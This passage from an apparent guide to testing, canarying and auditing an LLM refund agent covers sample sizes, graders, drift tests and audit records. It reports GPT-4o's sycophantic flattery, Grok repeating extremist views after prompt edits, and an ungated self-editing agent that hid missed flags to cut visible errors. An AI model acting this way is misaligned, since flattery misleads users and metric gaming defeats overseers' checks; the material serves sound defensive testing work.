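In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically reduced the required sample by a factor of 2.15. The retailer can estimate its own correlation from a small pilot. It should be careful with standard calculators, because several give a sample size for unpaired samples, which is easy to adjust wrongly. In one of Kotawala's examples, the wrong adjustment gives 515 cases when the test needs 1,028.

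#### Why repeated runs are not new cases

The retailer could reach 155 runs by giving one refund request to the agent 155 times. That would measure the agent's behaviour on that request very well and reveal almost nothing about other customers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variation between cases from the random variation between runs. With $m$ cases and $k$ runs of each, the variance of the measured difference is

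$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{mk}$$

Running the same cases more times reduces only the error from variation between runs. For example, suppose the variances are 0.03 between cases and 0.10 between runs. With 81 cases run once per version, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points. Running each case five times per version reduces it to 2.5 points, but further runs cannot reduce it below 1.9. Running 405 different cases once each would take the same number of runs as running the 81 cases five times, and would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points.

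Running each case several times is still useful when good cases are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that in paired comparisons the random variation between runs is usually larger than the variation between cases. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) points out that McNemar's test does not measure this random variation because it treats each result as fixed. The retailer can instead calculate each case's pass rate over several runs and use a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for scores that are not simply right or wrong. Software randomly swaps the "old" and "new" labels within each case thousands of times and counts how often this produces a fall in the pass rate as large as the one observed.

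Test cases can also be too similar. Ten requests about broken kettles that differ only in the customer's name are little better than one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to adjust for such clusters. If the results within a cluster always agree, the whole cluster counts as one observation. Kotawala made a similar adjustment to a comparison of ten leading models on a broad benchmark, treating each academic subject as a cluster. After the adjustment, the benchmark was too small to separate six of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, up from four.

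Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing test cases whose results never change. They ran one benchmark ten times with some added randomness, and 5,604 of its 12,032 questions gave the same result every time. The remaining questions included most of those whose results changed after compression. Removing cases with stable results could be a mistake when testing a prompt edit, because an agent may refuse to send a refund to a stranger's card in every run until somebody deletes the sentence that forbids it. The retailer should keep such cases.

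### Comparing against harmless rewordings

Even a statistically sound test may detect a difference unrelated to the edit's meaning. As described earlier, adding full stops to RA Fisher's initials and changing "great" to "a great man" altered a small model's answers by several points. If any rewording of prompt 42 would shift the agent's behaviour a little, a large enough test will detect a difference for every edit.

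Acharyya and colleagues therefore compare a new query with a whole family of harmless rewordings. They choose several rewordings of the original, estimate how often the model answers "yes" to each, and do the same for the new query. The test statistic is the distance to the closest rewording:

$$T = \min_j \bigl|\hat{p}_j - \hat{p}_{\text{new}}\bigr|$$

If $T$ is larger than a limit that allows for random error, the new query has changed the model's behaviour more than rewording does. In the experiment, adding the full stops rarely pushed $T$ above this limit. Changing "statistician" to "eugenicist" usually did, and changing it to "geneticist" did with enough responses.

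The method needed at least two million responses to guarantee a false alarm rate below 10%, and the whole experiment used more than 20 million. This cost only about $200 with a small model and one-word answers, but two million conversations with the refund agent would cost $100,000 at five cents each. The theory covers only yes-or-no answers and assumes that the rewordings' rates are evenly spread, which they were not in the experiment.

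A retailer could use the idea informally by having the refunds manager approve ten rewordings of prompt 42 and staff run each on the same 300 cases. If the rewordings pass between 87% and 91% of the time, a result of 88% for prompt 43 is unremarkable, while 80% suggests that the apology itself has an effect. Staff should also run prompt 42 several times unchanged to measure how much the results vary without any rewording. A wide range among the rewordings would be a warning about prompt 42. Even if some rewordings pass only 80% of the time, the retailer should not accept that rate merely because it is within the range, since customers would still suffer from the failures.

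### Testing relations between outputs

Sometimes staff don't know the right answer to a case but do know how two answers should relate. If a customer asks for a partial refund on a scratched table, several amounts may be reasonable. But the amount should not change when the customer's name does. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and Bhardwaj adapts it to agents. For the refund agent, the relations might include these:

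- Changing the order of the four retrieved passages does not change the decision.
- Changing the order of the 12 tool descriptions does not change which tool the agent uses.
- A small typing error in the customer's message does not change the amount.
- Making the purchase older never turns a refusal into a refund, if nothing else changes.

Because the agent is random, it will sometimes break these relations even when working normally. If it pays a borderline request 90% of the time, two runs of the same request will disagree $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time. Bhardwaj therefore compares how often the old and new versions break each relation, which requires the same statistics as comparing pass rates.

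These tests are easy to create, since software can generate thousands of name changes and reordered passages. But an agent can satisfy every relation and still be wrong. For example, an agent that refuses every refund treats all names equally, but it also refuses valid requests.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Language models often grade answers that are too varied for simple software to check. Bhardwaj notes that such a grader adds its own randomness and suggests that the measured pass rate is the agent's accuracy multiplied by the grader's. That formula leaves out bad answers that the grader passes. If $p$ is the true share of good answers, $a$ is the chance that the grader passes a good answer and $e$ is the chance that it passes a bad one, the measured pass rate is

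$$pa + (1-p)e$$

Suppose the grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time then scores 87.5%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 80%. The true fall is 10 points, but the measured fall is 7.5. If each version is tested on separate cases, detecting the fall takes 297 runs per version, compared with 155 with a perfect grader.

Averaging several grades for each answer, which Bhardwaj recommends, reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Prompt 43 could cause a consistent error, because a grader biased towards polite answers might pass more wrong decisions when they include an apology. The retailer should have staff grade a sample of answers from both prompts, without knowing which prompt produced them, and compare the grader's mistakes on each. It should also put the grader's model and instructions under version control, and use the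 same grader for both prompts.

### Testing whole conversations

A test set of single messages would miss problems that arise when customers explain themselves over several turns, but recorded conversations are hard to replay. If prompt 43 leads the agent to ask for a photograph at turn two, the customer's recorded third message won't answer that request.

One solution is to replay the first five turns exactly as they happened and test only the sixth reply. This allows a clean comparison, but it cannot show whether the new version would have led the conversation elsewhere. The retailer can also have another language model play the customer, giving it facts such as the purchase date and an instruction to get upset if refused. That tests the whole conversation, but the simulated customer adds randomness and must also be kept at a fixed version. Either way, a conversation counts as one case,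 even if graders score all six replies.

Huo and colleagues recommend grading the steps an agent takes as well as the result, since many failures are visible only in the steps. For example, an agent might pay the right refund by luck, without looking up the order. They also recommend testing in an environment close to the real one and checking what the agent changed, such as database records. For the refund agent, a grader could confirm that the simulated payment system recorded exactly one refund. Making that system fail occasionally would also show whether the agent pays twice after a timeout. Few developers run such tests. In a study of open-source agents that Huo and colleagues cite, only 7% to 8% of tests covered security, performance, resilience and similar requirements.

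### A gate for automatic changes

Some systems propose changes to their own prompts and tools, and may do so too often for staff to judge each test. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) describes a gate that accepts or rejects such changes automatically. The setting is a simulated credit business that screens alerts about companies' owners. An agent must flag an alert if, for example, a person on a sanctions list owns at least 25% of the company, and clear it otherwise. Partway through, the regulator's interpretation changes, perhaps raising the limit to 40%. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so the agent flags too many alerts until somebody updates its harness.

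The gate compares each proposed harness with the current one on past cases. Suppose the proposal aims to reduce false flags. Among the $n$ cases that the agent should clear, let $r$ be the number that the proposal corrects and $w$ the number that it newly gets wrong. The improvement and its estimated variance are

$$g = \frac{r-w}{n}, \qquad v = \frac{r+w}{n^2} - \frac{(r-w)^2}{n^3}$$

If $C$ is the set of all past cases that the current harness gets right, the gate admits the proposal only if

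$$g - 1.96\sqrt{v} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{cases in } C \text{ that the proposal gets wrong}}{\text{all cases in } C} \le 0.005$$

The proposal must produce a statistically clear reduction in the type of error that prompted it, and may turn at most 0.5% of previously correct decisions into errors. If the proposal aims to reduce missed flags, $n$ is the number of cases the agent should flag. The gate logs its decision before any change takes effect, so the change can be audited, but a hosted model's behaviour may still not be reproducible.

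One rejected proposal was to ignore sanctions listings. Among the 4,561 cases that the agent should have cleared, it corrected 287 false flags and added 4. This improvement of 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 5.5 to 6.9) met the first condition. But the change also made 864 of the 6,696 previously correct decisions wrong (12.9%), mostly by clearing owners whom the agent should have flagged.

Akhtyamov ran 90 simulations with the gate and compared them with two alternatives. One removed the gate and accepted any proposal that reduced the errors visible in recent cases. The other kept the gate but judged proposals by the answers that were correct under the old interpretation.

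| | With the gate | Without the gate | Gate with old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 7,449 | 5,353 | 8,490 |
| Admitted | 144 | 550 | 0 |
| Admitted, but harmful on held-out past cases | 0 | 309 | 0 |
| Simulations ending with over 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 | 0 |

The ungated system did so badly because analysts checked every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so they noticed nearly all the false flags and few of the missed cases. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was to flag less. In one group of simulations, the agent ended up missing 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged, while its rate of false flags looked excellent. A retailer could make the same mistake by judging its agent on complaints, since customers complain about unfair refusals but rarely about refunds they should not have received.

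The gate rejected everything because the old answers contradicted the new interpretation. If an owner holds 30% and the limit has risen from 25% to 40%, the correct decision is now to clear the case, but the old answer is to flag it. A correct proposal therefore seemed to introduce errors, and the gate rejected the exactly correct harness 470 times. Akhtyamov's solution is to have people write the new interpretation as an executable rule and use it to relabel the past cases. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 to 45 days, the refunds manager must similarly correct the expected answers before anyone tests the new prompt. Those corrections need careful approval because the test will favour prompts that match them, even where they are wrong.

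The experiment supports the design of the gate more than its use with real language models. The agent was a fixed rule that made random errors 2% of the time, and the proposals came from a random search over a short list of edits that included the right one. Akhtyamov calls the check that found no harmful changes "weak by construction", because the held-out cases came from the same stream and followed the same rule as the cases that the gate used. Better evidence comes from later cases, on which the gated agent missed no more flags than an agent with the correct harness.

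The 0.5% tolerance would probably be too strict for a real model. In the simulation, each case had the same random error under the old and new harnesses, so most of the randomness cancelled out. Even so, the gate blocked the correct harness in five out of ten simulations in the hardest group. Doubling the tolerance fixed this without letting anything harmful through. With a real model, the errors would not cancel. When Kübler and colleagues reran Llama 3.1 8B, about 1.5% of its right answers became wrong, so this gate would have blocked the unchanged model as a regression. An operator should first measure how often the old version's right answers become wrong on a rerun, and set the tolerance above that rate.

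People who edit prompts by hand also need to test their chosen edit on held-out cases, which they did not use to select it. If they try 40 useless edits against the same cases, one will probably meet the gate's first condition by luck.

### What a finite set of cases can show

No test set can cover everything that customers might write. The refund agent retrieves 4 passages per turn. If each comes from a different page in a set of 5,000, there are about 26 trillion possible combinations of pages, even before counting variation in what customers write. Developers can measure some kinds of coverage, such as which tools the agent uses during testing. If it uses only 9 of its 12 tools, a regression in the other three would go unnoticed. But Huo and colleagues report that there is no accepted standard for how many tests are enough, and that developers mostly rely on their own judgement. Even experienced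 developers miss regressions, as Anthropic did with one in its coding agent, Claude Code.

A random sample can put a limit on how common a failure is. If an agent with a true failure rate of $q$ handles $n$ independent cases, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $q$ gives an upper limit of about $3/n$. If the retailer tests 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no improper refunds, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. At 20,000 conversations a day, that allows up to 200 improper refunds daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a day, the retailer would need to test 60,000 conversations and find no failures.

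That limit applies only to conversations like the ones in the sample. Attackers choose their messages to find whatever the tests left out, and what ordinary customers write changes too. If a persuasive text spreads on a forum next week, none of the 60,000 conversations will contain it.

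## Releasing a change in stages and detecting drift

If prompt 43 passes its regression tests, the retailer can still release it in stages to limit the damage from any regression the tests missed.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives copies of live messages, but customers see only the old version's replies. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists this as a common first stage for models and prompts. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends it for high-risk medical uses, because staff can check accuracy and safety without putting patients at risk.

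For the refund agent, the harness would send each copied message to both prompts and show the customer only the reply from prompt 42. It would send prompt 43's proposed refunds to a simulated payment tool and its memory entries to a separate store. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* warns that copied traffic can interfere with the live system when the two share stored data. If the shadow agent wrote to the real memory, it could affect customers who had never seen one of its replies.

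A shadow run, like a replay of recorded conversations, can't show how a conversation would have gone under prompt 43, because the customer is responding to prompt 42's replies. The harness therefore has to run prompt 43 on the live conversation so far at every turn and compare only the next reply.

### Canary releases

In a canary release, a small share of customers use the new version, and staff compare their results with everyone else's. Google gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. Limiting the traffic protects most users but makes the fault hard to see on a chart of the whole service, so staff need separate figures for each version.

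A 5% canary gives prompt 43 about 1,000 of the refund agent's conversations a day. By the sample-size formula, detecting a 3-point fall requires 1,396 graded conversations from each version, so the canary needs two days. If prompt 43 really is 3 points worse, about 60 more customers will have a bad conversation during the canary, compared with about 1,200 in a full release over the same two days.

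The retailer can get an answer sooner by grading more of the old version's conversations, which are plentiful. With 5,000 graded conversations from prompt 42, it needs only about 890 from prompt 43, less than one day's supply. The total to grade rises from 2,792 to about 5,890, which is affordable if a model does the grading but probably not if staff do.

Google notes that customers may behave differently on different days, so the old and new versions should run at the same time, as in regression testing. Google also advises running only one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can affect each other's results.

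Even a simultaneous comparison covers only the customers who wrote during the canary. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal study of canaries on shifting data, where the new version may itself result from the shift. For example, staff might write a stricter prompt after a week of persuasive messages copied from a forum. The prompt could work well while those messages keep arriving, then make the model refuse too many honest customers once they stop.

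The harness should assign each customer, not each message, to a version. Otherwise one conversation could contain replies from both versions. Memory can also mix the versions. If a customer moves back to prompt 42, the model may read a note saved under prompt 43. Keeping each customer on one version for the whole canary avoids this if the two groups do not share notes.

The choice of measure matters as much as the number of conversations. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* how the bank Nubank released ten variants of an agent for card delivery questions, each starting with 1% of traffic. Customer satisfaction eventually rose by 37 points, and the share of customers who needed no human help rose by 29. But they warn that an agent can improve its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to staff. A retailer that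 measured only satisfaction might therefore approve a prompt that handed over every difficult request.

### Soak periods

A soak period is the minimum time a change must spend at one stage before moving to the next. According to Amazon guidance quoted by Graphite, a typical software release at Amazon waits at least an hour after the first small stage and at least 12 hours after the first group of regions. It may also wait for a minimum number of requests, so that a period of low traffic does not count as a successful test.

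*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. For the refund agent, that means 1,000 to 4,000 conversations, enough to detect a fall of about 3.6 points at the low end and 1.7 at the high end. A smaller shop with 1,000 conversations a day would have only 50 after a day at 5%, and could reliably detect a fall only if it were about 19 points or more. An operator should therefore set soak periods by number of conversations as well as by hours.

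Operators usually want a canary to finish in minutes or hours, but a statistical comparison can take days, as *Canary Release*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, points out. The retailer can use different checks at different stages. Google suggests starting with a small canary and the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, then enlarging it to study subtler effects. A plan for prompt 43 might look like this:

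| Stage | Conversations a day | Minimum time | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | 1,000 copies | 1 day | Proposed refunds that differ from the live agent's |
| 1% canary | 200 | 1 day | Failed tool calls, blocked actions, total refunds |
| 5% canary | 1,000 | 2 days | Graded pass rate |
| 25% canary | 5,000 | 1 week | Rare failures, complaints |
| Full release | 20,000 | Until the next change | Drift |

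The week at 25% is meant to catch failures that the smaller canary would probably miss. If prompt 43 sends one customer's address to another in one conversation out of 2,000, there is a 37% chance of no cases during the two days at 5%. A week at 25% would produce about 17 cases, so the retailer should also use software to check for that failure from the start.

Staff should decide in advance what will stop the release. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatic rollback after a leak alert or an abnormal pattern of tool calls. A leaked address should stop the canary at once, but staff can wait for the planned comparison before acting on a slightly lower pass rate.

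### Rollback, and what it leaves behind

Rollback means returning to an earlier approved version. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* recommends restoring the whole configuration, because an old model may depend on an old index or other components. Prompts and models also depend on each other. When Nubank moved an agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model stopped looking up customers' details before it answered, and Gupta and colleagues had to add an instruction telling it to do so. Restoring only the old model would pair it with a prompt written for the new one. The retailer should therefore restore the whole previous manifest.

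Switching the harness to the old manifest may take only seconds, but it does not undo what happened under the new one.

Some conversations will still be in progress when prompt 42 replaces prompt 43. If a customer was told "your refund is approved" under prompt 43, that sentence stays in the context, and the model may act on it at the next turn. Staff could take over the conversations in which a customer was promised something under prompt 43.

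Memory lasts longer. If one conversation in ten produces an entry, two days of a 5% canary leave 200 entries, and four days of full release leave 8,000. Restoring yesterday's copy of the memory would also delete good entries customers added since. Storing the baseline's digest with each entry is better, because the harness can then withhold everything written under prompt 43 while staff check it.

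Actions are the hardest to reverse, because they change things outside the agent. Nubank designs its action tools so that repeating a call has no further effect. In the refund agent, this would stop a retry from paying a customer twice, but it would not recover the first payment.

Suppose prompt 43 causes the 3-point fall by leading to refunds that should be refused, at $40 each. The retailer loses $2,400 in the two-day canary, compared with $96,000 in four days of full release. It may well let customers keep the money, since they did nothing wrong. It could reduce the loss by holding the canary's larger refunds for a day, which gives staff time to cancel them.

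### Drift with no known change

After every customer has prompt 43, the agent can still get worse even if the retailer changes nothing. The model's supplier may alter something, the memory may accumulate bad entries, or customers may start asking for different things. To detect this, staff could grade 200 randomly chosen conversations a day and compare the pass rate with the baseline of 90%.

If the baseline rate is known exactly, only the new conversations add random error. With the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number needed to detect a fall from 90% to 87% is

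$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10} + 0.842\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13}}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 670$$

At 200 a day, staff would have enough on the fourth day.

This assumes that they know when to start counting, but nobody announces the start of drift. Running a fresh test every morning on the previous day's 200 conversations seems a natural solution. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in 30 days is

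$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Each test would also have only about a 40% chance of detecting a 3-point fall.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried a common drift check that repeats an ordinary test on the most recent results whenever a new result arrives. The check raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

#### Tests that allow constant checking

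Staff can avoid these false alarms with a sequential test, as in regression testing. The score starts at 1. After each graded conversation, software multiplies the score by the probability of that result at an 87% pass rate divided by its probability at a 90% pass rate. A failure therefore multiplies the score by $0.13/0.10 = 1.3$, and a pass multiplies it by $0.87/0.90 \approx 0.967$.

If the true rate is still 90%, the average multiplier is

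$$0.1 \times 1.3 + 0.9 \times \frac{0.87}{0.90} = 1$$

The score then has no tendency to grow on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that such a score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Setting the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the rate is 87% from the first day, the score takes about 670 conversations on average to reach 20.

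The weakness of this simple test is that passes keep lowering the score while the agent is working well. After 30 ordinary days, the score would typically be less than a billionth, and a 3-point fall would take about another month to push it up to 20. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, solves this by never starting a step from below 1:

$$S_t = \max(1,\, S_{t-1}) \times \begin{cases} 1.3 & \text{if conversation } t \text{ fails} \\ 0.967 & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

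The name comes from the usual formula, which uses logarithms to turn the multiplication into a sum. Because the score keeps returning to 1, a false alarm will happen eventually. Staff choose the limit based on how often they can tolerate one. With a limit of 500, false alarms would be about 630 days apart on average.

| Method, with 200 graded conversations a day | Chance of a false alarm in 30 days | Time to detect a 3-point fall |
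|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 5% | 4 days, if staff know when to start |
| A fresh test every day | 79% | 2 or 3 days on average |
| CUSUM with a limit of 500 | About 5% | Just under 6 days on average |

The CUSUM takes six days, two more than the planned test, because it has to allow for drift starting at any time. A 3-point fall would affect about 3,500 conversations in those six days, so a retailer that finds this unacceptable has to grade more conversations.

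The CUSUM also needs an accurate baseline. An estimate of 90% from 1,396 conversations has a standard error of 0.8 points, so the true rate could easily be 89%. False alarms would then come about every 50 days instead of every 630. The retailer should set the baseline from several weeks of graded conversations, if it can be confident that the agent was stable during those weeks.

Li compared Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a version of the betting test that adjusts its bets to past results. Both kept false alarms below 10%. When the grading model changed slightly, Page–Hinkley detected the change in 8% of runs and the betting test in 97%. But the change came after only 300 items in these runs, so the comparison provides little evidence about drift that begins after months of stable behaviour.

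#### Finding out what has changed

If a language model does the grading, an alarm may mean that the grader has changed. To check for this, Li has the current grader regularly grade a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. Because the answers and the human grades stay the same, a lasting shift in the grader's scores must come from the grader.

When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the grader, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. With a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120. These results required 200 fixed answers and a regrade after every fifth item. With 50 answers and a regrade after every twentieth item, the method attributed a simulated grader change to the product in 48 of 60 runs.

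The retailer could combine this with a daily rerun of fixed refund requests on a test account. Each possible cause would then produce a different pattern:

| What has changed | Scores on live conversations | Scores on fixed requests | Scores on old answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' messages or memories | Change | Stay level | Stay level |
| The model, tools or documents | Change | Change | Stay level |
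| The grader | Change | Change | Change |

If the scores on old answers shift, staff can't trust the other two columns until they repair or replace the grader, because the agent may have changed as well.

An overall pass rate can hide a serious problem in one topic. Suppose furniture accounts for 5% of the refund agent's conversations and its pass rate falls from 90% to 50%. The overall rate falls by only 2 points, but the daily sample now contains five furniture failures instead of one. In Li's simulations, a test that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall confined to one topic, but separate tests for each topic could. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for drift that researchers deliberately trained into models. As in regression testing, separate tests need stricter limits.

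Staff can also watch the agent's tool calls, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests. This needs no grading, so it can cover every conversation. If the agent normally pays a refund in 30% of its 20,000 daily conversations, a rise to 32% is far too large to be chance. The increase might still be the right response to a batch of faulty kettles, so an alarm should start an investigation. The operator sets separate triggers that determine whether re-evaluation is also needed.

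### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Change | Live | Checks before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, to shorten delays | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Internal tests found slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays |
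| Old reasoning removed from sessions idle for over an hour; a bug then removed it at every later turn | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Code reviews, automated tests and use by staff found no problem |
| A system prompt limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final replies | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Several weeks of internal testing found no regression |

Anthropic knew the first change had a drawback but misjudged how much users would mind, and it missed the other two regressions. The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and each of the three affected a different part of the traffic, so users reported what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first the company could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its own use reproduced the problems.

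Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic describes idle sessions as a corner case, but the developer Simon Willison, a heavy user, had 11 of them open at the time and estimates spending more time in them than in new sessions (Willison, 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). A sample of real sessions would probably have included many that the tests left out.

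Anthropic discovered the length limit's effect when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Weeks of earlier testing had missed the effect, mainly because the evaluations were too narrow. A canary release would have helped only if staff had measured code quality.

Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It will use soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence. More staff will also use the public build. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives the difference between staff and public builds as one reason the problems went unnoticed.

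### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

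The update had passed OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction over the testers' doubts.

The live comparison was meant to catch problems the evaluations missed, but it measured user approval, which a model can earn through flattery. Adding more users to the trial would have made the estimate of approval more precise, but approval would still have been the wrong measure.

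After two days of watching early use and feedback, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt edit was an emergency change that took effect faster than the rollback, which could not withdraw advice users had already received.

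OpenAI has since said that behaviour and personality problems can block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement rather than a number. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback, and announce even subtle updates.

### Grok, February to July 2025

xAI's failures with Grok, its chatbot, began with people changing the system prompt without proper approval. In February 2025, an employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The employee had not asked anybody to confirm the change, according to an xAI co-founder quoted by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, and eWeek reports that code reviewers missed it. Users found the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt. The company says that it reversed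 the edit immediately once people had pointed it out, but gives no exact time.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI admitted that the edit had bypassed its existing review process. Users noticed the replies, which stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI explained the incident nearly two days after the edit.

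The harness can check the prompt's digest against the manifest to stop an edit that bypasses the regression tests and canary. xAI promised to add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to keep a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub.

A different kind of failure followed less than two months later, on the night of 7 July, when an update to other code restored old instructions to Grok's context, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the company switched the chatbot off, according to its statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Staff tested the instructions to find the lines responsible, removed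 the old code and reorganised the system.

Nobody had made an unauthorised edit this time, so a rule about who may change the prompt would not have helped. Reading the published prompts would not have helped either. Staff updated their history by hand, and Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear anywhere in it. An operator needs the harness to compute the digest from the text it sends to the model, after all the code that assembles the prompt has run.

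## Audit trails and what they can reconstruct

A digest can confirm which text the model received, but nobody can recover the text from it. The retailer needs an audit trail to explain a refund weeks after the agent paid it. An audit trail is a lasting record of what the agent received, what it did and which rules applied.

### The record of one action

Suppose a customer buys a coffee machine for $180 on 2 March and asks for a refund on 15 April, 44 days later. The retailer accepts returns for 30 days, but the agent pays. In May, the finance team wants to know why. The harness should have saved a record like this:

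| Field | Entry for the disputed refund |
|---|---|
| Time and place | 15 April, 14:12, fourth turn of the conversation |
| Configuration | The manifest digest, and the model identifier the supplier returned |
| Context | A digest of the full text, and a reference to each part in order |
| Origin of each part | For passage 2: the gifts page, version 6, edited by a marketing author on 11 April |
| Tool calls and replies | Order lookup: bought 2 March, $180. Refund: $180, accepted |
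| Permissions | Version 9: order lookup done, amount within the cap |
| Approvals | None needed below $200 |
| Outcome | The reply to the customer, and the payment number |

Staff can use the manifest digest to find the exact prompt, tools and code, and the references to find the passages, memory and messages. The permissions and approvals show why nothing stopped the payment. The origins show who supplied each piece of text, and when. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes saving the source and digest of each piece of text an agent takes in, along with the tool call that produced it and labels for its integrity and confidentiality.

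The same paper notes that many harnesses replace the older part of a conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long. The summary may leave out an order number or a rule such as "no refunds after 30 days". The harness should log which identifiers and rules the summary kept, with a pointer to the full transcript and its digest.

The harness should also write part of the record before it calls the refund tool and the rest afterwards. If it crashes in between, staff can see from the unfinished entry that they need to check whether the payment went through.

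### Working back from the refund

Staff can start with the payment and work backwards:

1. The payment system lists one refund of $180, so the tool did what the agent asked.
2. The manifest digest matches an approved baseline, so nobody had slipped in an unapproved prompt.
3. The order lookup returned the right purchase date, so the agent had the information it needed to refuse.
4. Passage 1 gives the 30-day limit, but passage 2, from the gifts page, reads "You can return gifts within 60 days."
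5. The previous version of that page read "You can return gifts bought in December within 60 days." An author shortened the sentence, and the software that sorts edits let it through as a change of wording.
6. The customer never mentioned a gift, but a memory entry from last autumn records that this customer shops for "family".

The record shows only that the memory entry and the gifts page were both in the context. The agent may have assumed from the memory entry that the coffee machine was a gift and then applied the wrong limit. It may also have ignored both texts and paid because the customer was upset, or the model may have sampled an unlikely response. Asking the agent for its reasons would not settle this, because its answer would be newly generated text that could cite the gifts page whether or not the page had affected the decision.

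#### Testing the explanation

A replay can test it. Staff send the recorded context to the model again, with a simulated payment tool, and then repeat this with one part removed or changed. With 50 runs of each version, the results might look like this:

| Context | Refunds in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 41 |
| Without the gifts page | 4 |
| With the previous version of the gifts page | 5 |
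| Without the memory entry | 9 |
| Without either | 4 |

The first row is the control, and it shows that the refund was typical. If the agent had paid in only 1 of 50 runs, either the original refund would have been a rare outcome or the model would have changed since April. Removing the page lowers the refund rate by 74 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the page clearly affected this decision.

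Replays measure how much the page changes the probability of a refund. They cannot show with certainty what would have happened in the conversation on 15 April, but they can limit the uncertainty. If the measured rates are exact, at most 4 of every 41 refunds could have happened without the page, so at least 37 (90%) depended on it.

Removing the page prevents 37 of the 41 refunds, and removing the memory entry prevents 32. These counts add up to more than 41 because the mistake usually needed both parts, so dividing the blame into percentages would make no sense.

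The opposite problem arises if two pages contain the same error. Removing only one would leave the other in place, so the refund rate would hardly change and staff might clear both pages. They should therefore also remove suspicious parts together.

Staff can delete the page to test what would have happened if the search had not found it, or restore the previous version to test the effect of the author's edit, which is usually what the retailer wants to know. Deleting a long passage also shortens the context, which could have a small effect, so staff might instead replace it with an unrelated passage of similar length.

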